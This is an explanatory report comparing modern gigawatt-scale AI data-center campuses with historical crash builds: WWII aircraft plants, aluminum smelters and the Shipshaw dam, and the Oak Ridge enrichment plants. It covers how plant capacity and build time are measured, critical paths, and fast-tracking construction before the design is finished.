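# Historical precedents for building gigawatt-scale industrial facilities quickly

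## What counts as gigawatt scale, and how build time is measured

A gigawatt-scale industrial facility produces or consumes about a billion watts of power. Large power stations have operated at that scale for decades, and so have some aluminum smelters and uranium enrichment plants. Since 2024, AI companies have been building data-center campuses at this scale too, which are groups of buildings full of the chips that train and run AI models. The largest take about two years or slightly less to go from empty land to operation, according to *AI data centers*, a dataset that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits.

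Older projects are the best evidence of whether a company or government could build a gigawatt-scale campus much faster in an emergency, because wars, arms races and power shortages have pushed builders to finish very large plants in one to four years. But published records give both plant size and build time in several different ways, and mixing these up can lead to an error of a factor of three in either.

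### Measuring size

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* derives that average by dividing the city's yearly consumption, about 9 million megawatt-hours, by the 8,760 hours in a year. Seattle's peak use is about 1.7 GW, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). The size of a load therefore depends on whether one means its average or its peak.

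An industrial plant's rated capacity is the most power it can produce or draw by design, and its average power is usually lower. For power stations, the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* defines the capacity factor as actual output divided by the maximum possible output over the same period. In 2024, American nuclear plants had a capacity factor of more than 92 percent, gas plants about 60 percent and solar plants about 23 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Generation Capacity?* (2025). The gas figure is low partly because operators turn gas plants up and down to follow demand. At these rates, a gigawatt of reactors averaged about 920 MW, and a gigawatt of solar panels about 234 MW. Rated capacity is the better measure for studying construction, since builders have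 to install all of it regardless of how much the plant later runs.

A second ambiguity is whether a gigawatt figure measures heat or electricity. Most power stations make heat first and then turn part of it into electricity. Energy Education's *Megawatts thermal* gives the example of a coal plant that needs 3,000 MW of heat to produce 1,000 MW of electricity, with the other 2,000 MW leaving as waste heat. Engineers write GWe for electrical gigawatts and GWt for thermal ones. The wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and had no turbines, so their ratings are entirely thermal. Comparing such a rating directly with a data center's electrical demand would make the reactor look about three times too big.

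It also matters whether a plant produces its gigawatt or consumes it. A power station is a single construction project, but a factory or data center that draws a gigawatt also needs a gigawatt of generation and the lines to carry it. If the local grid has enough spare power, the build time covers only the facility itself. Otherwise the owner needs dedicated power, meaning generation built mainly for that site, and the opening date depends on whichever project takes longer. Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, combines the two approaches, starting with gas generation at the site and adding a grid connection as it grows.

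A data center's power can mean the total the site draws or the smaller amount its computers get after cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that peak total demand is 1.2 times the demand of the computing equipment at sites run by the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. At those ratios, a campus that draws 1 GW in total has between about 710 and 830 MW of computing equipment. Analysts infer many estimates of that equipment's power from the number and size of the cooling units visible from above, so these estimates are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

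The campus itself has four main parts:

- The buildings are long, low halls.
- The power supply includes a substation, which takes electricity from the grid, and backup generators that usually burn diesel. Some sites add gas turbines.
- The chips sit in racks a little over two meters tall, and a network links them so that they can work on one job. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.
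- The cooling system pumps liquid through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and equipment outdoors then releases it into the air.

Servers and networking make up about two thirds of the cost, which is an unusual proportion for a heavy industrial plant.

### Four clocks

Build time can be measured in four ways, because writers differ on when it starts and when it ends. Some count from the decision to build, others from when crews break ground. Some stop at first output, when the plant first does its job at any scale, and others at full output, when it reaches its designed capacity.

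A hypothetical company decides in month 0 to build a campus of ten buildings, each drawing 100 MW. It works on design, permits and equipment orders until it breaks ground in month 8. The first building starts operating in month 20 and the tenth in month 36.

| Start of the clock | To first output | To full output |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 20 months | 36 months |
| Ground broken | 12 months | 28 months |

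The company could truthfully say that it had a campus running in 12 months, but that figure describes a 100 MW building. The full gigawatt took 36 months, so quoting 12 months as its build time would be misleading.

Sources also count build time from different starting points. The *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, for the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) reactor database, defines the start of construction as the first major pour of concrete for the base of the reactor building. For data centers, Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. Crews have usually cleared and excavated a reactor site well before the first concrete pour, so nuclear build times leave out early work that data-center build times include.

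Finish dates are also defined inconsistently. The IAEA keeps separate dates for a reactor's first chain reaction, its connection to the grid and its entry into commercial operation, when the contractors hand it over to the owner. WNISR and Visionscarto count grid connection as the startup in their interactive chart of reactor construction, but they note that expected dates may refer to "completion" or "commissioning" instead. Some AI companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the chips are online. Epoch AI looks for documents or for signs of finished cooling and power equipment, and by default assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. Some first-output dates for AI campuses are therefore estimates, and a difference of a month or two between sites means little.

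The gap between first and full output can be long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation 18 months later, in September 2027.

For an emergency, the most informative measures of build time start at the decision to build. A company that has already spent a year on designs and permits will look quick when measured from ground-breaking, but a government starting from nothing would have to spend that year too, or find a way to skip it. Decisions are harder to date than ground-breaking, because large projects often win approval in stages and the early stages may leave no public trace. Many histories therefore give only a ground-breaking date, and the time before it has to be estimated separately.

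### The critical path

To estimate how much faster a project could have gone, we need to know its critical path as well as how long it took. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest possible finish. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, describes it as the longest path through the sequence of activities. Tasks off that path have some float, which is the time they can slip without delaying the project's finish.

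Suppose a project has three tasks of 10 months each: design, construction, and equipment installation. Done one after another, they take 30 months. If each task starts when the one before it is half done, construction starts in month 5, installation starts in month 10, and the project finishes in month 20, although each task still takes 10 months.

In this example, the builder also depends on a delivery it cannot speed up. The last two months of installation require a large transformer, a machine that changes the voltage of incoming power, and the manufacturer cannot deliver it before month 24.

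| Schedule | Design | Building | Installation | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Months 0–10 | Months 10–20 | Months 20–30 | Month 30 |
| Overlapped | Months 0–10 | Months 5–15 | Months 10–20 | Month 20 |
| Overlapped, transformer in month 24 | Months 0–10 | Months 5–15 | Months 10–18 and 24–26 | Month 26 |

The transformer would not have delayed the sequential schedule, because the installers would not have needed it until month 28, four months after delivery. In the overlapped schedule, they need it in month 18 and wait six months, so overlapping the work saves four months instead of the planned 10.

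If the owner doubles the workforce and puts up the building in five months instead of ten, the project still finishes in month 26, because the transformer is on the critical path and the building is not. Transformers and turbines are typical long-lead equipment, which buyers must order many months ahead because few companies make them. To save time, the owner has to get the transformer sooner, for instance through a government order that moves this customer to the front of the manufacturer's queue. Getting it before month 18 would save no more time, because the three original tasks would again set the finish at month 20.

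GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists the usual ways to shorten a critical path and their side effects. Adding people and equipment to a task, which schedulers call crashing, raises costs and can lower quality if the extra workers have less experience. Overtime costs more per hour and lowers morale. Running tasks in parallel can overextend the available workers and introduces risks that the original sequence avoided.

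### Building before the design is finished

The most important kind of parallel work in the history of fast projects is fast-tracking, in which crews start building before engineers finish the design. *Successful Design in Fast Track Projects* (Construction Industry Institute, 2007) describes the method as standard for industrial plants and reports that in many cases construction starts with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. The risk is that engineers will change their plans for a machine after the crew has poured its foundation, forcing the crew to break up the concrete and start again.

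A modern plant at Hanford shows the risks of fast-tracking, or starting construction before the design is finished. In 2000 the US Department of Energy hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build a plant that would turn radioactive waste into glass, for $4.3 billion and by 2011. GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2012) reported that by May 2012 the estimated cost had reached $13.4 billion and the completion date had slipped to 2019. The plant was more than 55 percent built, but its design was only 80 percent complete, whereas civilian nuclear industry guidelines call for at least 90 percent before construction begins. Engineers still had no reliable way to keep the waste mixed in its tanks or to stop flammable hydrogen from building up. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Regarding the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant at the Hanford Site* (2020) confirmed that fast-tracking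 had contributed to large cost increases and delays. By then the court deadline for starting up two of the main facilities was the end of 2033.

The overlap seems to have contributed to the delay, though the mixing and hydrogen problems would have taken time to solve under any schedule. The overlap added the risk that parts built or fabricated before engineers solved those problems might not work with the solutions.

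Fast-tracking appears to work much better on ordinary projects. *Fast-tracking's impact on project change* (Ibbs, Lee and Li, 1998) compared 108 construction projects and found that heavily fast-tracked ones generally had no more changes than the rest. The study's result is about the amount of change, so each change could still cost more once the concrete is in place. Still, it is evidence against the idea that overlap is reckless in itself. GAO's explanation that the method suits well-defined and less complex projects is consistent with both findings. At the waste plant, the Department of Energy was overlapping construction with the development of new technology as well as with design.

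AI campuses seem closer to the well-defined end. Amazon's data centers are similar enough that Epoch AI confirmed a site in Mississippi by comparing aerial pictures of it with a known site in Indiana. A company that has already built the same hall elsewhere can pour foundations early with little risk of redoing them. The risk is higher for the cooling and power equipment inside, which has had to change as racks draw more power.

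### Comparing projects of different sizes

Comparisons of build speed also need to account for capacity. xAI brought its Colossus 1 data center online in 122 days, but the site drew 140 MW, about a seventh of a gigawatt. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after construction began. That works out at about 1.1 MW a day for Colossus 1 and 1.6 MW a day for Abilene, so Abilene was due to add power faster despite its longer schedule. The daily rate isn't a fair measure by itself either, because a large site can raise it by putting up many buildings at once, even if each one takes as long as it would alone.

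The historical cases range from a few hundred megawatts to many gigawatts. Some of the plants produced power and others consumed it, and the recorded build times start and end at different points. Each case therefore includes the plant's power in megawatts and the start and end points used to measure its build time.

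## Wartime factories and the power for aluminum, 1940–1944

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build at least 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in total between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. In 1944 they built more than 96,000.

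Aircraft of the period were largely aluminum, and smelters use electric current to separate aluminum from its ore. The aircraft program therefore needed gigawatts of electricity for smelting, though no aircraft factory drew close to a gigawatt itself. The buildup is a useful precedent because companies built very large factories in a year or two, and because someone had to find the power for the smelters.

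### Government-owned plants

Money caused the first delay. In June 1940 Roosevelt's defense advisers wanted the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright to run a new aircraft-engine plant near Cincinnati. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, offered to lend the company the whole cost at 3 percent, to be repaid only out of the price of the engines it sold. The company would keep the plant afterwards. Curtiss-Wright still refused, because military orders might stop long before the plant had paid for itself, and because the repayments would have raised its apparent profit, which Congress had just capped at 8 percent.

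Other manufacturers balked too. Seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them, according to "Expansion of Aircraft Production" in the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Congress gave way in October, replacing the profit cap with a tax on excess profits and letting companies write off new defense plants over five years instead of sixteen to twenty.

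Many companies and banks still would not take the risk, and government ownership was the arrangement that worked at scale. The Defense Plant Corporation, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up in August 1940, paid for plants, kept title to them and leased them to private companies, which could buy them after the war. The government thus took on the risk that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, leaving the company with the risk of running it badly. By 1945 the corporation had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion.

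The corporation's staff aimed to act on every request within 24 hours. The War Department telephoned its applications in the morning, the lawyers had begun drafting contracts by lunch, and the company had its money the next day. The corporation could act this quickly because the military agencies chose the projects and it did no vetting of its own. The terms were also mostly standard, which left little to negotiate.

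The government negotiated new aluminum capacity without standard terms. In 1941 planners realized they needed at least 600 million more pounds of aluminum a year. The corporation's staff had a deal ready with a new producer, Reynolds Metals, when Jesse Jones, who ran the parent lender, took over and bargained personally with Alcoa, until then the country's only producer. Less than a tenth of the new capacity was available when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. American Affairs blames Jones's delays, which seems a little hard on him. The talks with Reynolds had only begun in June, so even a smelter financed immediately would have had to open within six months to be running by December. Officials probably lost more time by believing, through most of 1940, Alcoa's assurances that it had plenty of capacity.

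Building this quickly weakened oversight. The corporation's final audit found "excessive disregard of cost", and the corporation kept such poor records that at the end of the war it couldn't be sure it had recovered every plant it had paid for.

### Tools ordered in advance

In a wartime factory, as in a data center, the equipment could cost more than the building. According to the Army Air Forces history, the jigs, dies, tools, materials and other production equipment for the 1940 expansion cost more than constructing the new plants. Machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, had long lead times. Many took six months or more to make, and some manufacturers had an 18-month backlog.

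Machine tool manufacturers were reluctant to expand because the War Department had abruptly canceled their contracts at the end of the First World War. So the Defense Plant Corporation placed pool orders. It promised to buy tools of a given kind before anyone had decided which factory would get them, and advanced 30 percent of the price in cash. Tool production could then start while the factories were still being planned, and officials could send the finished tools to the most urgent projects. Pool orders covered nearly half of all the machine tools that American companies made between 1941 and 1945.

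Having tools already in production when a contract was signed probably shortened the critical path more than the quick loan approvals did. It could save months, while the approvals saved only the days they cut from contracting.

Britain and France had also given the industry a head start by ordering American aircraft from 1938 and paying for factory extensions to build them. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million in January 1941. The official history estimates that this early funding brought peak production forward by as much as a year, so counting from Roosevelt's speech somewhat understates how long the buildup took.

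### Cost-plus contracts

Manufacturers said they could not quote a price for a bomber they had never mass-produced while wages and material prices were rising. Most aircraft contracts therefore paid cost plus a fixed fee, under which the government reimbursed the company's audited costs and added a set sum for each aircraft delivered. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, describes the system.

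Such a contract lets work begin before anyone knows what it will cost, and it allows the customer to change the design without renegotiating the price. It also gives the company little reason to economize. Later in the war, the rules made this worse by taxing away most profit above 4 percent of costs. Ilzetzki points out in the 2024 appendix to the study that a company at that limit in effect collected 104 percent of whatever it spent, so cutting costs reduced its profit.

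### Dividing up the steel

By 1941 ships, tanks, aircraft and the factories to build them were competing for the same metals. The government first responded by giving each contract a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill the higher-rated contracts first. Ratings ran from A to C with ten steps in each, but no official wanted to be responsible for delaying a tank, so almost everything was rated A-1. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten steps, and it later added higher ratings, up to AAA. The Manhattan Project, the program to build the atomic bomb, would also depend on its priority rating.

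A rating only says who goes first. It doesn't check whether there is enough steel for everyone holding one. The Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board announced in November 1942, dealt in quantities instead. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) defined the controlled materials as carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, and the plan worked as follows:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the War Department, estimated how much of each metal its programs needed.
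2. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors attached allotment numbers to their orders and passed them on to subcontractors. The numbers worked as ration tickets at the mills.

Misuse could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The plan started with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

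Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) argue in *The Paradox of Planning* that the plan came too late to rescue war production, though many historians have credited it with doing so. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. By then the metals were no longer very scarce. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies issued their main contractors allotments for only 88 percent of the available aluminum. The growth of munitions output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. They find no similar jump when the plan took effect, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

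One explanation for the slow start is that factories take time to build and equip, and that companies rushed in, as if to a gold rush, once the government offered good profits at little risk.

The timing evidence is even stronger for construction than for munitions, since a plan that started in April 1943 can't have sped up factories built in 1941 and 1942. A working allocation system might still have helped in July 1942, when the government had to cut back shipbuilding because it was short of steel plate, valves and turbines. Setting one up took eight months from the announcement to compulsory use. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suspect that staffing was a large part of the reason, because the planners' files deal almost entirely with the search for people who understood materials control and would move to Washington.

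### Willow Run

The best-known factory of the buildup was Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. Charles Sorensen, Ford's production chief, had promised to build a four-engine B-24 bomber every hour. Crews began clearing hundreds of acres in spring 1941, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy*. The later dates come from The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

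| Date | Stage | Time since land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1941 | Crews clear the site | – |
| End of 1942 | Bombers on the assembly line | About 20 months |
| April 1944 | 453 aircraft in one month | About 3 years |
| September 1944 | 6,000th aircraft, with 650 a month planned | Almost 3½ years |
| June 1945 | Last aircraft | Just over 4 years |

The plant fulfilled Sorensen's promise in April 1944, working two nine-hour shifts six days a week. Getting there took three years, and bombers were already on the line for nearly half of that time. By 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". It never reached the 650 bombers a month because the government cut its B-24 orders in favor of the longer-range B-29.

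Output climbed slowly, largely because the bomber's design kept changing, and Ford's methods depended on a fixed design. Its engineers had replaced the soft metal dies usual in aircraft work with hard steel ones, which were more precise and lasted longer, but each change to the aircraft meant expensive and slow changes to the assembly line. Design changes pose the same risk in fast-tracked construction. Across the industry, the Army responded by buying standard models straight off the line and sending them to separate modification centers for the changes needed at the front.

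Staffing was the other difficulty. Women made up some 35 percent of the workforce at its peak, or more than 15,000 people, which implies a total of around 43,000. Many workers were new to aircraft and had to start in classrooms. Ilzetzki cites a figure of up to 50 percent of workers leaving Willow Run each month, compared with an average of about 4 percent across aircraft plants.

Other plants show a similar gap. Bell Aircraft's B-29 program at Marietta, Georgia, began in December 1941, and large-scale production started in early 1944. Output per hour of work then rose sevenfold by the end of the war. In Kansas City, the government built a bomber plant in 1941 for North American Aviation to run, and its output per hour nearly tripled between early 1943 and mid-1945. Smithsonian magazine dates the construction of the Dodge-Chicago engine plant to 1942. The plant had 6.3 million square feet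 of floor space and made 18,000 engines for the B-29.

Chrysler broke ground on the Detroit Tank Arsenal in September 1940 and finished its first tank seven months later, in April 1941. This looks faster partly because first output here means only one tank, and because tanks were closer to what a car company already knew how to make.

According to the official history, the work of providing aircraft factories nationwide was virtually complete by December 1942. Aircraft production peaked about 15 months later, in March 1944. The buildings went up quickly. Ilzetzki compared investment records with the floor space that aircraft plants reported using, and found that spending on structures typically produced working floor space about nine months later.

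A data center should reach full operation sooner after construction than Willow Run did, because its operator doesn't need to train tens of thousands of people to rivet. But wartime construction times don't include the further year or more that factories took to reach full production.

### Did the rush make factories more productive?

Economists disagree about whether wartime pressure made American industry more efficient. If builders and operators learn to work faster under pressure, emergency timelines could keep shrinking as a program goes on.

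Ilzetzki thinks it did, at least in aircraft. His data come from monthly reports that every manufacturer had to file with the Army Air Forces, and they cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The reports record the hours of work spent on the last plane of each month, along with floor space and shifts, so he could measure productivity in aircraft instead of dollars.

Earlier studies had found that plants with more experience were more productive, but the government sent its orders to plants that were already doing well. Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using shifts in military strategy. When generals wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, orders rose at bomber plants whatever their efficiency. He therefore predicted demand on each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft.

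An extra 1 percent of demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The effect was about the same for total factor productivity, which measures output against labor and capital together. In plants with the least slack, which had started the war running their equipment hardest, the gain in output per hour was 60 percent larger than elsewhere, and the gain in total factor productivity was twice as large.

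He calls this "learning by necessity", and the plants' histories suggest how it worked. Managers switched from near-handcrafting to assembly lines and sent more work to small feeder plants, whose share of the hours in a typical aircraft rose from 10 to 30 percent. At Boeing's Seattle plant, output per hour rose 240 percent after Pearl Harbor, even as newcomers with a year or two of experience replaced skilled craftsmen. The improvement came from reorganizing the work so that parts arrived in the right number at the right place.

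In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the economic historian Alexander Field finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. He starts the comparison in 1941 because most of the economy was still on a peacetime footing. Field calculates productivity growth as the growth of output minus both 0.7 times the growth of labor and 0.3 times the growth of capital. Capital grew by 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, which alone subtracts two percentage points. A good part of the decline therefore reflects plant and equipment that the country had acquired without a matching rise in peacetime output.

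An earlier article, *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023), estimates that productivity fell even faster during the war years, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. Field considers such figures less certain because there is no reliable way to price a bomber that only one customer can buy.

Field attributes this to repeated changes in what the country made. Suppose a plant gets steadily better at building B-24s, then retools for B-29s and starts again at a much higher cost. Costs fall during both runs, yet the plant may end up no more efficient than when it began. Shortages made things worse because manufacturers hoarded materials and production lines stopped and started. Most of the special-purpose tools were scrapped after the war. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), a summary of Field's work, reports that the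 government's stock of surplus goods peaked at $14.4 billion in mid-1946.

I would not treat these as rival answers to one question.

Ilzetzki compares the same model in the same plant from month to month, so his measure mostly leaves out the cost of switching models and scrapping tools. Field counts those costs, but comparing 1941 with 1948 gives little evidence of how well a bomber plant was running in 1944. Both can be right, since pressure made plants better at repeating a task, and each change of task was expensive for the economy. A crash program would then get faster with practice only as long as it kept building the same thing.

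### Power for the smelters

Smelters of the period used roughly 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity per pound of aluminum. American capacity peaked at 1.84 billion pounds a year in 1943, and running at full capacity would have taken about 2.1 GW of continuous power. Making up the 600-million-pound shortfall that planners identified in 1941 needed almost 700 MW.

In the United States, much of that power came from dams that the government had started before the war. In 1941, when the government put up $250 million for new aluminum plants, TIME's *More Aluminum* reported that for additional plants of its own, Alcoa was depending heavily on electricity from Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River, and from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency. The smelters could be built quickly partly because the government had already spent years developing the power supply.

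The wartime project closest to a gigawatt was the aluminum smelter at Arvida, in Quebec, Canada. It became the world's largest in 1942 and passed 340,000 tons a year, according to the City of Saguenay's *The Second World War*. At 10 kilowatt-hours a pound, producing that much aluminum takes nearly 800 MW. To help supply this power, the smelter's owner built the Shipshaw hydroelectric plant nearby on the Saguenay River.

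TIME's *Giant in the Hills* gave the turbines' total capacity as 1,020,000 horsepower, or about 760 MW. Other accounts give figures as high as 1.2 million horsepower, or about 895 MW. Global Energy Monitor's *Shipshaw hydroelectric plant* lists the current rating as 1,145 MW, but that figure covers 13 turbines, one more than the wartime design, so it does not apply to 1943.

Construction at Shipshaw began in 1941. By mid-February 1943 three generators were running, and the builders planned to add one a month until they had twelve, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Canada's "Mystery" Power Plant* (1943). On that schedule the last would have started in November 1943. If the generators were of equal size, each added about 63 MW, so the plant had about 190 MW in February and was due to gain about 2 MW a day. That is slightly more than the 1.6 MW a day planned at Abilene, but it covers only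 the last stage of the work, after most of the digging and concreting, whereas the Abilene figure covers the whole project from the start of construction.

The Shipshaw powerhouse also drew its water from an existing reservoir, formed in the early 1930s by a dam just upstream at Chute-à-Caron. Its construction time of two to three years therefore does not include damming the river, and a comparable plant on an undammed river would probably have taken longer.

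Wartime Housing Limited, a government company, also built more than 500 houses for workers at Arvida. It used pre-cut frames and prefabricated panels, which crews could assemble quickly and take apart for use elsewhere.

The TVA built Douglas Dam, in eastern Tennessee, even faster. It took just over a year (February 1942 to February 1943), partly because the TVA reused much of the design of Cherokee Dam, which it had recently completed nearby. But Douglas has a capacity of only a little over 100 MW, about a seventh of Shipshaw's.

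## Oak Ridge, 1942–1945

The Manhattan Project enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb at what is now Oak Ridge, Tennessee, near Knoxville. The Army acquired about 59,000 acres there in late 1942. Within three years, its contractors had built three enrichment plants, code-named Y-12, K-25 and S-50, along with a power station and a town that peaked at 75,000 people.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom the bomb needed. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1 percent heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by using that small difference in weight, and each pass through the equipment gains very little. A plant therefore has to repeat the step thousands of times or run many machines side by side, which takes large buildings and a lot of energy.

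K-25 used gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. The main chain had 2,892 stages. At Y-12, electromagnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve. In S-50's tall, steam-heated columns, the lighter molecules drifted toward the hot wall.

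In November 1942 nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work. The project's committees sent both gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method to full-scale construction without building pilot plants first (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Roosevelt approved the program on 28 December. The project added the S-50 thermal diffusion plant a year and a half later, when the other two methods were in trouble.

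The costs below come from Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, and run to the end of 1945.

| Plant | Approved | Ground broken | First output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | December 1942 | February 1943 | Early 1944 | $478 million |
| K-25 | December 1942 | June 1943 | About March 1945 | $512 million |
| S-50 | June 1944 | July 1944 | By end of October 1944 | $16 million |

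Y-12 and K-25 together accounted for just over half of the project's $1.89 billion in spending. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent. Building on remote farmland added to the expense, as the Oak Ridge headquarters and shared utilities cost another $156 million.

Planners originally expected the town of Oak Ridge to hold about 13,000 people. K-25 employed 12,000, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. Y-12's operator had to hire and train almost 5,000 people in 1943, before any of the plant's equipment worked reliably.

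### Y-12 without a pilot plant

In January 1943, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, told the Y-12 contractors he wanted the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and 96 vacuum tanks, running by 1 July. The construction firm Stone & Webster broke ground on 18 February, a month before the designers settled the main features of the plant. Soon the drafters couldn't produce blueprints fast enough for the crews.

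The first racetrack was ready for trials in the autumn, but it failed. The tanks leaked, and the magnets pulled them out of line. Worst of all, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the track down in mid-December and sent the coils back to their manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning.

The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944. By the end of February, a year after ground-breaking, it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 percent. That was enough for laboratory samples and for feeding the next stage of the plant, but far too little for a bomb. The first four tracks didn't run together until April, four months late.

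Skipping the pilot plant may well have saved time overall, though it made the first winter chaotic. A pilot plant would probably have exposed the dirty oil on one magnet instead of a whole racetrack, but it would have taken time to build and test, and the breakdown left Y-12 without a working track for only about a month. Skipping it also made Y-12 expensive to run. Operations took 37 percent of Y-12's spending, compared with 11 percent of K-25's, though Y-12 had been producing for about a year longer.

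### The K-25 power house

K-25's coal-fired power station is the part of Oak Ridge most like a modern power project. The Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge, hired J. A. Jones as the main builder on 18 May 1943. Surveyors started work on 31 May, and construction began the next day.

The dates up to the first turbine come from the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area*, and the later dates come from the Army's construction history of K-25 (Manhattan District, 1947).

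| Date | Stage | Time since ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1943 | Ground broken | – |
| October 1943 | Crews start erecting the first boiler | 4 months |
| Mid-December 1943 | First turbine erected | 6½ months |
| 15 April 1944 | First turbine in service | 10½ months |
| Late November 1944 | All eight large generators in service | Almost 18 months |
| July 1945 | Last of 14 generators in service | 25 months |

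The station's rated capacity was 238 MW. Twelve of its 14 generators were running by late November 1944, and the other two were small, so 18 months is a fairer measure of the time to full output than 25. That is an average of a little over 0.4 MW a day from ground-breaking. This rate is well below the 1.1 MW a day of Colossus 1 or the 1.6 planned at Abilene, but the Oak Ridge builders had to supply the generating station as well as a building that used its power.

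The crews worked around missing infrastructure and materials. Until a rail spur opened in September 1943, trucks hauled structural steel about 15 miles from the nearest siding. Workers enclosed the boiler house by December only by hanging tarpaulins in place of the windows, which hadn't arrived.

Unusually, the station could generate power at different frequencies. American power grids run at 60 hertz, and the speed of an ordinary alternating-current motor depends on the frequency of its power supply. In mid-1943 the mechanical engineers did not yet know how fast K-25's compressors would have to spin. With ordinary grid power, they would have had to settle the speed first or risk buying motors that ran at the wrong one.

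The electrical engineers designed some of the generators to run anywhere between 45 and 65 hertz, and others to supply a constant 60 or 120. The process designers could then adjust the compressors' speed after everything was in place. Nearly all of K-25 ran well at 60 hertz, with one section at 120, so the plant hardly needed the variable range. But including it let construction start months before anyone could know which frequencies the plant would need.

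The engineers reduced the risk of starting construction before the design was finished by identifying the value they did not yet know and building equipment that would work across its plausible range. Such equipment costs extra, but much less than replacing a power station.

### A plant with no barrier

The barrier was a much bigger gamble, because no comparable design would work without one. In late 1942 nickel was the leading candidate material, but there was serious doubt that manufacturers could make enough reliable barrier before the war ended. Crews poured the first foundations of the main process buildings in October 1943 and began putting up steel in January 1944, when nobody had yet made barrier of good enough quality. The K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* records the plant's nickname, "the world's largest pilot plant".

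The builders reduced the risk by opening K-25 in pieces. They first tested a single cell of six stages in April 1944, the month the first turbine started. In June they did a trial run of one whole building under simulated conditions. They intended that building to serve as the pilot plant the project had skipped, so that they could make any changes in the buildings still under construction. They next opened a section just large enough to enrich uranium from 0.7 to 0.9 percent uranium-235, then the rest of the plant in four more sections.

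The engineers also found a faster way to prepare the site, which was about 2 million square feet of uneven ground. Ordinary foundations would have needed several thousand columns of different lengths, each with its own calculations. Instead, the engineers leveled the site with earth. They compacted it in thin layers at a controlled moisture content until it could bear the same load as undisturbed soil, although rain could stop the work.

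The barrier's delay is hard to see in K-25's production dates. The first full schedule, from August 1943, called for 5 percent enrichment on 1 June 1945. A revised schedule a year later moved that to 10 June and added a target of 0.9 percent by 1 January 1945. The plant missed the January target by about two months, according to the Manhattan District, but reached the higher enrichments on time or early.

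K-25 was supposed to produce fully enriched uranium by itself, but in late summer 1943 the managers cut the troublesome upper part of the chain and planned to finish the enrichment at Y-12. They now aimed for around 50 percent enrichment from K-25, and even that looked unlikely as the barrier crisis dragged on. In April 1945 K-25 was producing uranium enriched to 1.1 percent.

So the main effect of the delay was that the project had to build backup capacity. Groves doubled the size of Y-12, and engineers had to redesign and refit parts of it so that its first stage could accept K-25's weakly enriched product. In 1944 Groves added another plant, S-50, to supply feed in the meantime. The available figures don't separate the cost of these changes, and the barrier wasn't the only reason for them, since Los Alamos had warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as it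 had thought.

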